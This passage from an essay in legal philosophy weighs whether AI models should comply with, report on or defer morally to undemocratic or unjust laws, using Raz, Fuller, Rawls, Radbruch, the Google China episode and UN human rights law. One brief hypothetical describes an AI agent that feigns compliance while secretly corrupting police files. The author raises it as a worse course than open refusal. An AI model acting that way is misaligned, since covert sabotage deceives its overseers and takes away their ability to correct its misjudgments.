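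Even when Raz's test is met, it supports compliance rather than moral deference. A valid order replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting, but Hershovitz explains that she may still think about those reasons as long as she doesn't act on them. An AI that plans delivery routes under a junta should follow the speed limits even if it thinks they are badly designed, and it can say so to anyone who asks.

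Raz did not think even a just state could claim obedience to all its laws. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, gives three typical cases in which a citizen should obey:

- Government experts have written safety rules for dangerous tools, and they know more than she does.
- Everyone's barbecues are ruining a stretch of countryside, and a ban could finally get enough people to stop.
- She opposes a nuclear power plant, but blocking the road to it would encourage others to force the government's hand and would weaken its ability to do good.

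The third reason can also apply to outsiders. Raz notes that a foreign state may hold back to avoid disrupting a government's useful work, even though that government has no authority over it. A California developer has the same reason not to let its model help people sabotage a vaccination program, even one run by a dictatorship. But Raz had a relatively just government in mind, so under a dictatorship the reason applies to useful work like the vaccination program but not to the secret police.

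The first reason is weaker for someone who knows more than the state. Raz says the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals is not bound by the state's judgment of which ones are safe. An AI model that was more accurate about pharmacology than a health ministry would have less reason to defer to the ministry's expertise, though it might still have to follow the ministry's rules so that doctors, pharmacists and patients could rely on one another.

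### Stable rules, whoever makes them

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes eight ways a ruler can fail to make law. To avoid them, a ruler needs rules that are general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials who apply them as written. People who live under such rules can learn in advance what will get them arrested and plan accordingly. Fuller thought they owed the rules some loyalty in return, but only as long as the government kept governing this way.

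None of the eight requirements is about elections. Hong Kong under British rule met them fairly well for decades without a democratically elected government. China's rules for generative AI do well on publication and notice but badly on clarity, since almost any criticism could count as harming the nation's image.

The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller had confused effectiveness with morality. Poisoners also have principles of good practice, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit. Fuller answered that rulers with evil aims tend to avoid open rules. In 1934, Hitler had dozens of people killed without trial, and his government then passed a law declaring the killings legal. Fuller may be right about many tyrants, but apartheid South Africa published statutes that told Black people which neighborhoods and park benches they could not use, and the clarity of those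 statutes did nothing to excuse them.

Fuller's argument most strongly supports reporting the law. People can plan around a rule only if they know it, so an AI that accurately explains a dictatorship's tax code or exit visa rules helps them plan. The argument gives some support to compliance, but it supports withholding content only when a developer can tell what a speech law forbids. It gives no reason for moral deference, because a clear rule can still be wicked.

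### Would Rawls tolerate the UAE or China?

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that some countries that are neither liberal nor democratic deserve full and equal standing in the international community, and that liberal democracies should not sanction them or pressure them to become liberal. He called these countries "decent hierarchical peoples" and gave the example of Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that tolerates other religions but reserves the highest offices for Muslims.

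Rawls set demanding conditions for decency, and neither of the two real governments that matter most here seems to meet them.

| Rawls's condition | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|
| No aggressive aims toward other countries | Disputed: it fought in Yemen, and denies arming a militia in Sudan | Disputed: it threatens to take Taiwan by force |
| Basic human rights for everyone, including some freedom of conscience | Doubtful: it imprisons peaceful critics | No: it has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale |
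| Law that imposes real moral duties, and officials who sincerely believe it serves a common good | Possibly | Possibly |
| Consultation in which people can dissent and officials must give a serious reply | Very little | Some on technical matters, none on Party rule |

The last condition is the most revealing because it is Rawls's substitute for elections. The UAE's Federal National Council can only advise, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members and choose who may vote for the other half. In 2011 more than 130 Emiratis petitioned for an elected parliament with real powers. Two years later a court convicted 69 people, including several signatories, of plotting to overthrow the government. Migrants, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, have no seats on the council.

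China's government does consult the public. It published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, and the version it issued in July was milder in several ways. A company could therefore object to a deadline for retraining its models and hope for an answer, but it could not safely argue that people should be free to ask a chatbot about the 1989 protests.

Kok-Chor Tan and other liberal critics object that Rawls extends toleration to peoples at the expense of the individuals within them. A Kazanistani who wants equal access to office gains nothing from foreign governments' respect for her rulers. Rawls could answer that outsiders who force a country to reform take the decision away from its own people. That is a better argument against sanctions than against criticism, and Rawls said that citizens of liberal countries remain free to criticize decent societies.

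On Rawls's view, an AI developer might comply with local restrictions it dislikes in a truly decent country, out of respect for a people who had some say in them. But his toleration doesn't justify moral deference even there, because he thought Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent country, was less just than a liberal democracy. A model that followed Rawls could respect Kazanistan's institutions and still tell a user that barring non-Muslims from high office is unfair.

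### Walzer's presumption of fit

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, asks much less of governments. In "The Moral Standing of States" (1980), he argues that foreigners should presume a fit between a people and its government, because outsiders usually know too little about a country's history and loyalties to say that its people reject their rulers. The presumption no longer holds when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people, or in certain civil wars and wars of secession.

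Walzer imagines that the Swedish government has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if it were put in their water supply. He thinks Sweden should not use it, even if it would give Algerians a better government, because they have a right to a politics that grows out of their own history. People who worry about a single American chatbot talking to half the world have a similar concern. However, a chatbot's users can reject its arguments, while Algerians would have no chance to reject the change the chemical made to their views.

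David Luban, one of the critics Walzer was answering, replied that a government may fit its people only as a boot fits the face beneath it. If the army would crush a rebellion, the absence of one is little evidence that the government fits its people. Walzer partly accepts this, since he distinguishes the legitimacy that foreigners should presume a government has from the legitimacy it actually has at home. Its citizens may judge it a tyranny and rebel at any time.

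That distinction makes Walzer's argument hard to use for AI. He wanted to restrain foreign armies, and a chatbot that calls a blasphemy law unjust is not intervening militarily. Its user in Lahore also belongs to the political community and has every right to judge the government, and she may be asking for help in doing so. The presumption gives a developer a reason to have its model describe local institutions carefully and not assume that everyone there secretly wants American ones. It doesn't require compliance with the law or support withholding, and it can't support moral deference, because Walzer allows that the government may be illegitimate.

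### Google's censored search engine in China

Companies usually give more practical reasons for following undemocratic law. One is that a restricted service is better than none, a claim Google tested in China. Before 2006, Google's search engine for Chinese users was hosted abroad, and the government's filters slowed it down and sometimes blocked it. In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, which was faster but left out results that the government wanted hidden. The company admitted that removing results was inconsistent with its mission, but argued that providing no information, or a service too slow to use, was more inconsistent with it.

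Google had no official list of what to remove. According to Clive Thompson's "Google's China Problem" (*New York Times Magazine*, 2006), the company's engineers set up a computer in China, used it to try foreign websites one by one, and blacklisted those that the national filters blocked. Google was therefore enforcing its own guess at what the government wanted blocked. An image search for Tiananmen on google.cn brought up mostly tourist pictures, while the same search on google.com showed the tanks of 1989.

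Two precautions made google.cn more defensible. It told users when it had removed results, much as OpenAI now promises to do. Google also kept its email and blogging services out of China, so it had no emails stored there to hand over. The year before, a Chinese court had sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email account. He had sent abroad a summary of the government's instructions to newspapers about the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings.

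In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor its search results, and in March it began sending visitors from google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese government then blocked sensitive searches on that site itself. By the end of the year, Google's share of the Chinese search market had dropped from about a third to about a fifth, and its local rival Baidu had gained most of the difference. Since 2014 China has blocked Google's search engine almost completely.

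Google's departure left most Chinese users with Baidu, which also censors and had a worse reputation for mixing advertisements with results. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of a rare cancer after paying for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through a promoted listing on Baidu. A censored Google would probably have been better than no Google for medical questions like his. It was less useful for questions about 1989, where the tourist pictures could mislead anyone who missed the notice.

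The argument is weaker for chatbots, because they compose an answer instead of listing links. An account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests that leaves out the killings gives a false picture, even if every sentence in it is true. Developers who want to offer a restricted chatbot would do better to have it openly decline such questions than answer them with the forbidden parts missing. But China's technical standard limits how often a model may refuse questions about subjects such as the political system.

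The danger to users is a better reason for caution, whether or not the law is legitimate. For a woman in Pakistan who wants the satirical sketch about the Prophet, a warning will often be enough. Withholding the sketch is easier to justify when she may not be able to judge the risk, or when the text would endanger someone else, such as a relative whose phone she is using. Neither practical reason supports moral deference. Google, for example, complied with Chinese censorship without telling users that it was right.

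### Is there any general duty to obey?

A. John Simmons, an American philosopher, denies that most people have a moral duty to obey the law, even in good democracies. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he examines the usual grounds for such a duty and argues that each fails to cover most citizens. Few have consented to their government. Fair play binds people who willingly accept the benefits of a joint scheme, but most people receive clean streets and national defense without choosing to. Gratitude may call for some return, though not necessarily obedience.

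Other philosophers, including Rawls, appeal to a natural duty to support just institutions. Simmons answers by imagining an institute that does excellent work for philosophers and then sends them all a bill. However just the institute is, a philosopher who never joined doesn't owe it dues. Likewise, a person owes a state obedience only if she has some particular tie to it, and the quality of its laws doesn't create that tie.

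These grounds for obedience apply even less to an AI model, which has not consented to any government and doesn't accept public services in the way Simmons thinks fair play requires. Raz would also allow that people who identify with a community that deserves their loyalty may come to owe its law respect as part of that attachment. A user in Shanghai may feel such an attachment to China, but a model trained in California doesn't acquire it by answering her question. The model's developer is in a different position because it may have promised in a license or contract to follow local rules.

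Simmons thinks people often have good moral reasons to do what the law requires, such as not harming others, and he doesn't encourage them to break it. Raz agrees about the central cases, and says he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrained from murder out of respect for the law.

A defender of moral deference could also say that it requires much less than a duty to obey the law, since a reason to obey would be enough for an AI to give a law some weight. Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, proposes asking whether we have such reasons, which is an easier question, before asking whether we have an obligation. But a reason to obey a law is still a reason to act, so someone who has good reason to pay a tax can consistently believe that the tax is unfair.

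### Radbruch's formula

Gustav Radbruch had been Germany's justice minister in the 1920s and lost his professorship when the Nazis took power. After the war, German courts had to decide how to treat people who had done terrible things that were legal under the Nazis. One was Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who had informed on a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A Nazi court had the merchant executed. In 1946 a court in Thuringia sentenced Puttfarken to life in prison as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who had condemned the merchant were murderers.

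Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, sets out a rule that lawyers now call Radbruch's formula. Enacted law normally takes precedence even when it is unjust, but a statute must yield when its conflict with justice reaches an "intolerable degree." Where lawmakers deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch thought the core of justice, their statute was never law. He counted among these the Nazi statutes that treated people as subhuman and those that threatened death for trivial and serious offenses alike.

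Radbruch's formula leaves much bad law in force. He held that any statute is better than none, because it at least gives people certainty, and that justice itself requires some certainty. China's ban on content that harms the nation's image would probably remain valid under the first part of the formula, because it is unjust in much the same way as ordinary censorship. Pakistan's treatment of the Ahmadis is closer to being invalid, because it deliberately gives one group of citizens a lesser status.

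Under Radbruch's rule, a judge applies a tolerably unjust statute while still believing that it is unjust. Radbruch asked for no more than this compliance without moral deference. He also wanted to limit disobedience, and wrote that a higher court or new legislation, not every judge, should set statutes aside.

### The dispute between Hart and Fuller

Radbruch blamed legal positivism for leaving German lawyers defenseless against the Nazis. Positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as who enacted it, not on whether it is just. Hart (1958) defended positivism in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. Gross (2021) notes that Hart read Radbruch sympathetically but pointed out that outside Germany the separation of law from morals had accompanied enlightened liberal attitudes.

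They disagreed about another informer. In 1944 a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while home on leave. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a German appeals court found her guilty. Hart, relying on a report that later proved inaccurate, believed the court had done so by declaring the Nazi statute void. According to *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, he wanted people to say plainly that "laws may be laws but too evil to be obeyed." He thought Germany should have either let her go or punished her under an openly retroactive law, and he admitted that both choices were bad.

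In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller replied that Hart had ignored the internal "morality of order" that any legal system needs. Fuller doubted that the Nazis had kept enough of it for their decrees to count as law, since they passed retroactive statutes and their courts twisted the wording of others. Like Hart, he would have preferred a retroactive law for the informers, in his case to mark a clean break with the past.

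Whether a very unjust statute counts as law makes little difference to an AI deciding whether to comply. As Dyzenhaus (2022) explains in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, a positivist judge can call a statute valid but too unjust to apply, and she reaches the same result as a judge who denies that it is law. But the question matters when an AI tells people what the law is. If a gay man in Uganda asks whether his relationship is legal, an AI that followed Hart could truthfully tell him that the law forbids it, that he could go to prison, and that the law is unjust. An AI that followed Radbruch might tell him that such an unjust statute isn't law, which would be dangerous for him to believe because the police could still arrest him.

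### The East German border guards

German courts used the formula again after reunification. On December 1, 1984, two East German guards shot a 20-year-old man, Michael-Horst Schmidt, as he climbed the Berlin Wall with a ladder. He lay for more than two hours without proper medical help and died. East German law allowed guards to shoot to prevent serious crimes, and the authorities treated an escape like his as a serious crime.

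The Federal Court of Justice upheld the guards' convictions in November 1992. It acknowledged that the killings at the Wall were not comparable to Nazi mass murder, but still found it intolerable for a rule to put the closed border above an unarmed man's life. To make Radbruch's standard less subjective, the court looked to a human rights treaty that East Germany had ratified. It also held that East German judges could have interpreted their own statute to make the shooting illegal. The guards were young and low in rank, and received suspended sentences of less than two years.

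Their lawyers raised the serious objection that Germany's constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them. This ban also ruled out the retroactive statute that Hart would have preferred, and critics accused the courts of reaching the same result without calling it retroactive. The Federal Constitutional Court answered in 1996 that a state can't use this protection to shield people whose extreme injustice it had excused. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation either, but it relied on East Germany's own law and international law instead of Radbruch's formula. Three of its judges dissented in the case of a guard who had shot a swimmer in 1972.

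Radbruch thought an executioner could rely on the sentence and had no duty to check whether it was lawful. The German courts expected more of the border guards. A guard who shoots at someone running away has no judge's sentence to rely on, and the judges thought even an indoctrinated soldier should see that the killing was wrong. An AI agent that aimed weapons or tracked fugitives at such a border would be doing the guard's job. It couldn't plead fear for its life, the painful defense Radbruch allowed judges, and its developer would have had months to decide what it should refuse.

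### Who decides that a law is too unjust?

Kolt and colleagues rule out compliance with genocidal, slave and racist laws, but they don't say how unjust a law must be before an AI may disobey it. People sometimes break laws for good reasons, as in an emergency or an act of civil disobedience, and Kolt and colleagues value the possibility of resisting law. AI systems that never resisted any law would create problems of their own.

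Besides unequal treatment, they worry that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous and eventually erode the rule of law. Prosecutors who decide which cases to bring and judges who review statutes raise a similar problem. But a prosecutor handles cases in one district and answers to voters or superiors there, while a widely used model could refuse to apply a statute in every office in a country on the same day.

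Radbruch addressed this problem by giving the decision to a higher court, but a model that has to act within seconds can't refer the question to one. His concern about certainty still suggests two precautions. A developer can decide in advance which kinds of law its models won't help carry out and publish the list, so that governments and users know what to expect. It can also limit its models to refusing. If an agent declines to compile a list of Ahmadis for the police, the statute remains in force and officials can try to do the work themselves. If the agent instead pretended to comply and corrupted the files, it would be much harder to correct when it misjudged a law.

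The developer would still need a standard for deciding what belongs on the list. The German court took its standard from a treaty. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could likewise follow international human rights where national law violates them.

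## Can international human rights law decide which national laws an AI should disregard?

International human rights law gives fairly clear answers about blasphemy and criticism of rulers. It covers the most desperate abortion cases but not ordinary ones, and leaves same-sex marriage almost entirely to each country. A developer could use it to decide which national laws its AI should disregard, but would still have to make many of the hardest choices itself.

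Under a human rights floor, an AI follows national law only where that law is compatible with international human rights law. Kolt and colleagues raise this possibility but don't work out the details. The Oversight Board argues that AI companies already have a responsibility to respect human rights, and wants them to publish policies on how they will answer government demands that conflict with that responsibility. It cites the Global Network Initiative as a precedent. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies promise to ask governments for written demands, interpret those demands narrowly and, in some cases, challenge them in court.

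### What the UN expects of companies

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed separate standards for business, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. No court enforces them, but the Oversight Board applies them to Meta and now to AI developers.

Principle 11 makes a company responsible for respecting human rights whether or not the local government does. Under Principle 12, these rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and in the two treaties that turned it into binding law, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights.

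Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When national law prevents them from doing both, they should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights." According to the commentary, they should do this as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what they tried. The principle is stricter about gross abuses, which companies should treat as a legal risk everywhere.

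This is weaker than a human rights floor, because it doesn't require a company to ignore every law that violates human rights. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, lists the alternatives: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. A developer in Thailand could read the law against insulting the king narrowly, tell users when it has left something out, and contest any order that goes further. A developer that adopted the floor would commit itself in advance to breaking the law, and its employees in Bangkok might go to prison for it.

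Under Principle 19, a company whose business partner causes harm should use any influence it has over that partner. If it has none, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. For example, if the UAE's government used a custom version of ChatGPT to track down critics, OpenAI would have to press the government to stop or consider withdrawing the product. The Oversight Board also reads this principle as requiring developers to help businesses that build on their models understand when government pressure has affected the models' answers.

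### Blasphemy and criticism of rulers

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions without exception. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information "regardless of frontiers," but lets states restrict this second freedom if they meet three conditions:

- The restriction is in a law precise enough for people to know what it forbids.
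- It protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- It is necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply these conditions. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor the Covenant and interpret it in general comments (UN News, 2011). A government that restricts speech must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a specific threat. If it restricts speech to protect public morals, it can't rely on the principles of a single tradition.

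The Committee calls blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant unless they prohibit only what Article 20 requires states to prohibit: advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Even then, they can't favor one religion over another or punish criticism of religious doctrine. Pakistan's Section 295-C doesn't qualify for this exception, since it protects the Prophet of one religion and extends to innuendo. An AI applying the floor would write the satirical sketch about the Prophet, with a warning about the risk, unless the sketch incited hatred of Muslims.

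A determined prosecutor could try to stretch the exception. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Article 19* concedes that "hostility" is vague but points out that the Committee couldn't ignore a word in the treaty. Some scholars have also asked whether public morals could justify a blasphemy law. *Justifying blasphemy laws*, a 2020 article in the *Journal of Law and Religion*, takes up that question and acknowledges that many people share the position it argues about.

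The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient than the Committee. In 2018 it upheld a fine against an Austrian woman who had suggested at a seminar that Muhammad was a pedophile, partly because Austria wanted to preserve religious peace. At the UN, however, Secretary-General António Guterres has reaffirmed that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024). A developer would have to choose between the Court and the Committee when a law resembles Austria's, but neither offers much support for Pakistan's.

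The standard on political criticism is clearer. The UN Human Rights Committee says that even heads of state are "legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition," and that states should not forbid criticism of the army or the administration. It also says states may not prohibit a website or other "information dissemination system" from publishing something solely because it may be critical of the government. The Committee wrote this long before ChatGPT, but the wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot. China's ban on content that harms the nation's image would violate this standard if officials used it against ordinary criticism.

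The Committee is a little more cautious about insults to monarchs. It "expresses concern" about laws against such insults, but accepts that public figures may have some protection too. Article 19 clearly covers a flyer that attacks the Thai king's policies, but it might not cover one that falsely accuses him of murder, because the Covenant lets states protect reputations.

### Abortion

The Covenant does not mention abortion. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) derives standards on abortion from other rights, mainly a pregnant woman's rights to life, privacy and freedom from cruel treatment. States "must provide safe, legal and effective access to abortion" when her life or health is at risk, or when continuing the pregnancy would cause her substantial pain or suffering, most notably after rape or incest or when the pregnancy is not viable.

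El Salvador's total ban plainly fails this test. So does the Texas ban, which has no exception for rape or for a fetus that can't survive. The Committee had already applied a similar standard to a democracy in 2016, when it found that Ireland had subjected Amanda Mellet, an Irish woman, to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. She had traveled to Liverpool to end a pregnancy after doctors told her the fetus would die. Irish voters had put the ban in their constitution in 1983, and they removed it two years after the decision.

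The position is less clear for a healthy woman who doesn't want a child. The Committee lets states regulate abortion in such cases, but not in ways that push women toward unsafe procedures. It adds that states "should not" punish women who have abortions or the medical staff who help them. Read strictly, this would rule out almost every criminal ban. It would even count against France, which punishes doctors who perform abortions after the legal limit without a medical reason. But the Committee does not declare a right to abortion on request, and its shift from "must" to "should" suggests a weaker obligation.

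Some governments reject the Committee's approach altogether. In 2017 comments on a draft, the United States argued that access to abortion was outside the scope of the right to life. *UN Committee Says Children in the Womb Have No Right to Life*, published by C-Fam, a group that campaigns against abortion, quotes draft wording that would have let states protect unborn children as long as they respected women's rights under the Covenant. The paragraph on abortion in the final version omits that wording.

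The paragraph also leaves open whether a fetus is a human being with a right to life. An AI could rely on the floor to disregard El Salvador's ban, but not to answer "Is abortion wrong?" The floor is more useful on reporting and withholding. The Committee wants everyone to have access to "evidence-based information" about reproductive health, so an AI that followed the floor would explain how abortion pills work even where a state tried to forbid it.

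### Same-sex marriage

In 1995 and 1996, New Zealand officials refused to let two lesbian couples marry. The women lost in the national courts and complained to the UN. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Ms. Juliet Joslin et al. v. New Zealand* (2002), the women anticipated the argument that Parliament's decision deserved deference and replied that it deserved none because human rights were at stake.

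New Zealand relied mainly on the wording of the Covenant, and the Committee agreed with it. The Committee stressed that the right to marry is the only right in the Covenant granted to "men and women" rather than to "everyone" or "all persons" (extract in International Commission of Jurists, *Ms Juliet Joslin et al v New Zealand*, 2002). It concluded that states must recognize marriages between a man and a woman but need not recognize others. They may go further, as New Zealand's parliament did when it legalized same-sex marriage in 2013.

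The Committee has never overruled *Joslin*, but some later decisions support the opposite result. In 2017 it found that Australia had discriminated against a woman by denying her a divorce from the woman she had married in Canada. Australia granted divorces to people in some other foreign marriages that it did not recognize, including polygamous ones. The Committee could decide a new marriage case differently, but until it does, a law that reserves marriage for opposite-sex couples meets the minimum standard set by international human rights law, whether or not the law is fair.

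The Committee has, however, ruled against laws that punish gay people. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), it found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy. In 2012 it ruled for Irina Fedotova, a Russian activist whom a court had fined for displaying posters that said "Homosexuality is normal" near a school. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act therefore conflicts with the Committee's decisions by punishing both gay relationships and speech about them.

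Fedotova also brought the leading European case on recognition. In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights (2023) held that states must give same-sex couples some form of legal recognition and protection. The vote was 14 to 3, according to King's College London's *Law academic plays key role in judgment on same-sex couples in Russia* (2023). The judges rejected all three of Russia's arguments for its law, which were based on the traditional family, the views of the majority and the protection of minors.

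The court left states more freedom over the form of recognition. Law & Religion UK's *Is there a right to same-sex marriage under the ECHR?* notes that the judges had not by then read the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring same-sex marriage. Poland must offer same-sex couples some legal recognition, such as a registered partnership, but it need not let them marry. The judgment doesn't bind countries outside the Convention, so the minimum standard is higher in Poland than in the Philippines. An AI would need a connecting factor to choose between these standards, just as it does with national laws.

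### Can a treaty make up for missing elections?

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia have done neither. A developer can still point to Principle 11, under which its own responsibility doesn't depend on what a government has accepted. The developer therefore has a standard to follow, but in these countries it can't defend the floor by saying that the government agreed to it.

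Where governments did agree, it matters who they were.

| Country | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Government that joined |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Ratified in 1979 | A junta that had just taken power in a coup |
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | Elected president, with the Senate's consent |
| Uganda | Acceded in 1995 | Museveni's, before he first faced a presidential election |
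| Pakistan | Ratified in 2010 | Elected government |
| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | One-party government |

An AI that relied on treaty consent would put the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which a junta ratified for El Salvador, above the country's total abortion ban, which elected legislators passed about two decades later. Later governments have stayed in the Covenant, but this is weak evidence that Salvadorans approve of it, because it has no withdrawal clause and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that states can't leave.

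A state's consent to a treaty is a better answer to objections from its government than to objections from its citizens. Pakistan's leaders can't fairly call Article 19 a foreign imposition, because an elected government accepted it. But an unelected ruler's signature gives a treaty no more democratic legitimacy than his decrees have.

States can also accept a treaty with reservations, which exclude or limit some of its provisions. The UN Human Rights Committee would allow a reservation to parts of the right to free expression, but not to the whole right. Pakistan at first made several articles, including Article 19, subject to its constitution and Islamic law. It dropped that condition for Article 19 in 2011, after other countries objected. The United States accepted the ban on cruel treatment only to the extent that its own Constitution forbids such treatment, which weakens part of the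 Committee's case against the Texas abortion ban.

Some governments have issued rival declarations. In 1990 members of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which allowed free expression only within the limits of Islamic law. In 2020 more than 30 governments signed the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which denies any international right to abortion. Neither is a treaty, and most of the signatories still have obligations under the Covenant. But the Universal Declaration isn't a treaty either, so a developer that applies it to China needs a reason other than treaty status for preferring it. One reason is that the Cairo Declaration makes Islamic law the final authority, which people of other faiths have no reason to accept.

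The states that have joined the Covenant, not the public, choose the Committee's experts, and the Committee's general comments do not bind governments the way the treaty does. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations great weight, which is a good reason for a developer to do the same. The developer can give the most weight to points that follow closely from the Covenant's text, such as the limits on political censorship, and less to the paragraph on criminal penalties for abortion.

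The objection that a human rights floor overrules parliaments is harder to answer. Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek raised it in his dissent in *Fedotova*. He argued that a court can enforce rights against a majority only if states put those rights in a treaty, with their parliaments' consent. In his view, new rights need new treaties, and there should be "no social transformation without representation." He also pointed out that voters can amend a national constitution if they dislike a ruling, whereas changing the European Convention requires every member state to agree.

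Verfassungsblog's *No New Rights in Fedotova* replies to a similar criticism by arguing that the court interpreted the existing right to private and family life rather than creating a new one. In a separate opinion, Judge Darian Pavli wrote that majorities may have their own idea of a good marriage but can't use it to exclude a minority from legal protection. His point is close to Ely's concern about minorities who can't protect themselves through politics. It is a strong argument for some protection, but it doesn't show that judges should decide exactly what a couple receives.

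An AI company has less authority than either judge. States created the European court by treaty, and nobody gave OpenAI or Google a similar role. The company can partly make up for this by relying on published decisions, but it will often have to predict how the Committee would judge a law that has never come before it.

The democratic case for a human rights floor is strongest for political speech. People can't choose their lawmakers fairly if the government punishes them for criticizing it, so a law that forbids criticism undermines the usual reason for deferring to laws. This argument applies in China even though China hasn't ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It is a much weaker reason to disregard laws on abortion and marriage, because people with free speech and fair elections still disagree about those issues.

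### How models do on human rights tests

Researchers have begun to test whether models respect human rights, mostly using the Universal Declaration. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,152 invented scenarios in eight languages, covering 24 articles of the Declaration. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than limits on political and civil rights. This difference may partly reflect the law, because the treaty on economic and social rights lets states achieve them gradually as resources allow.

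The models also endorsed limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. That would be a serious problem for a minimum standard whose main appeal is that it applies to everyone. The researchers could change the answers substantially by changing the prompt, so a ministry deploying such a model might be able to weaken the model's commitment to human rights with a few instructions. The answers also depended on whether the models used a rating scale or replied freely, which makes any single score hard to trust.

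*UDHRBench* (2026), by researchers in Qatar and Jordan, covers all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 1,124 questions. Experts judged 4,496 answers from ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, and agreed with one another well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the answers were wrong, they usually justified violating a right on grounds of efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality, and rarely rejected the right openly. Governments give similar reasons for restrictive laws, so a model could accept a bad law because its official purpose sounds sensible.

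People don't always agree on what violates a human right. For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two of the researchers checked 150 model answers against the Declaration. Annotators disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts or former fighters as neighbors violates human rights or is just a personal preference.

A model could do well on questions about the Declaration and still misapply the Covenant, because the Declaration has no rule on blasphemy or on when a state must allow abortion. A more useful test would be to give models real statutes that the Committee has already considered and ask them, in several languages, which ones violate the Covenant. New Zealand's old marriage law would be a good one to include, because a model that simply favored the more generous outcome would say that it violated the Covenant, while the Committee found in *Joslin* that it did not.

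## How would the rival rules decide the same four cases?

The human rights floor is one of several rules a developer could use to decide whose law an AI follows. Six such rules all let an AI explain to a Texan how abortion pills work. They differ on whether it should order the pills for her, write satire or political essays that a government forbids, or tell a Ugandan that same-sex marriage is wrong.

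### Six rules for choosing a law

- Local law: the AI follows the law of the place where the user is.
- Home law: it follows the law of the place where its developer is based.
- Strictest law: it looks at every jurisdiction that claims authority over the request and follows the most restrictive.
- Democratic law: it follows the user's local law only if freely elected representatives or the voters themselves enacted it and the country is still a democracy.
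- Human rights floor: it follows the user's local law unless that law conflicts with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as the UN Human Rights Committee interprets it.
- Report only: it tells the user about every relevant law but treats none of them as a reason for a moral answer.

Under every rule except report-only, an AI that follows a law refuses acts the law forbids, leaves out content the law forbids, and leans toward the law's position when the user asks a moral question. If no law applies under a rule, the AI carries out ordinary requests and sets out the arguments on contested moral questions without taking a side. Report-only gives the AI no reason to withhold content, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should carry out an illegal request.

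Strictly speaking, an AI can't break most laws. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law places duties on persons, so an AI told to follow the law would have few duties to follow. Kolt and colleagues suggest the simplest remedy, which is to hold an AI to the rules that would bind a human doing the same thing.

Most of these rules have defenders, though usually as rules for conduct or content. OpenAI comes closest to the local-law rule, since it lets ChatGPT, within limits, leave out what a country's law forbids. Yahoo and Dow Jones argued in court for something like the home-law rule.

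*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for democratic law. It grants that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but argues that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. One reason it gives is that the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature into bodies with different electorates, so that a new law would need broad support.

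The Oversight Board's position is close to the human rights floor, and report-only resembles the reserve that Anthropic asks of Claude.

### What each rule decides

Suppose a California company built the model, the user in Texas is pregnant and wants the pills sent to her home, and the religious figure is the Prophet Muhammad. The table gives the most likely result under each rule, inferred from the laws and the Committee's decisions, not from tests of AI models.

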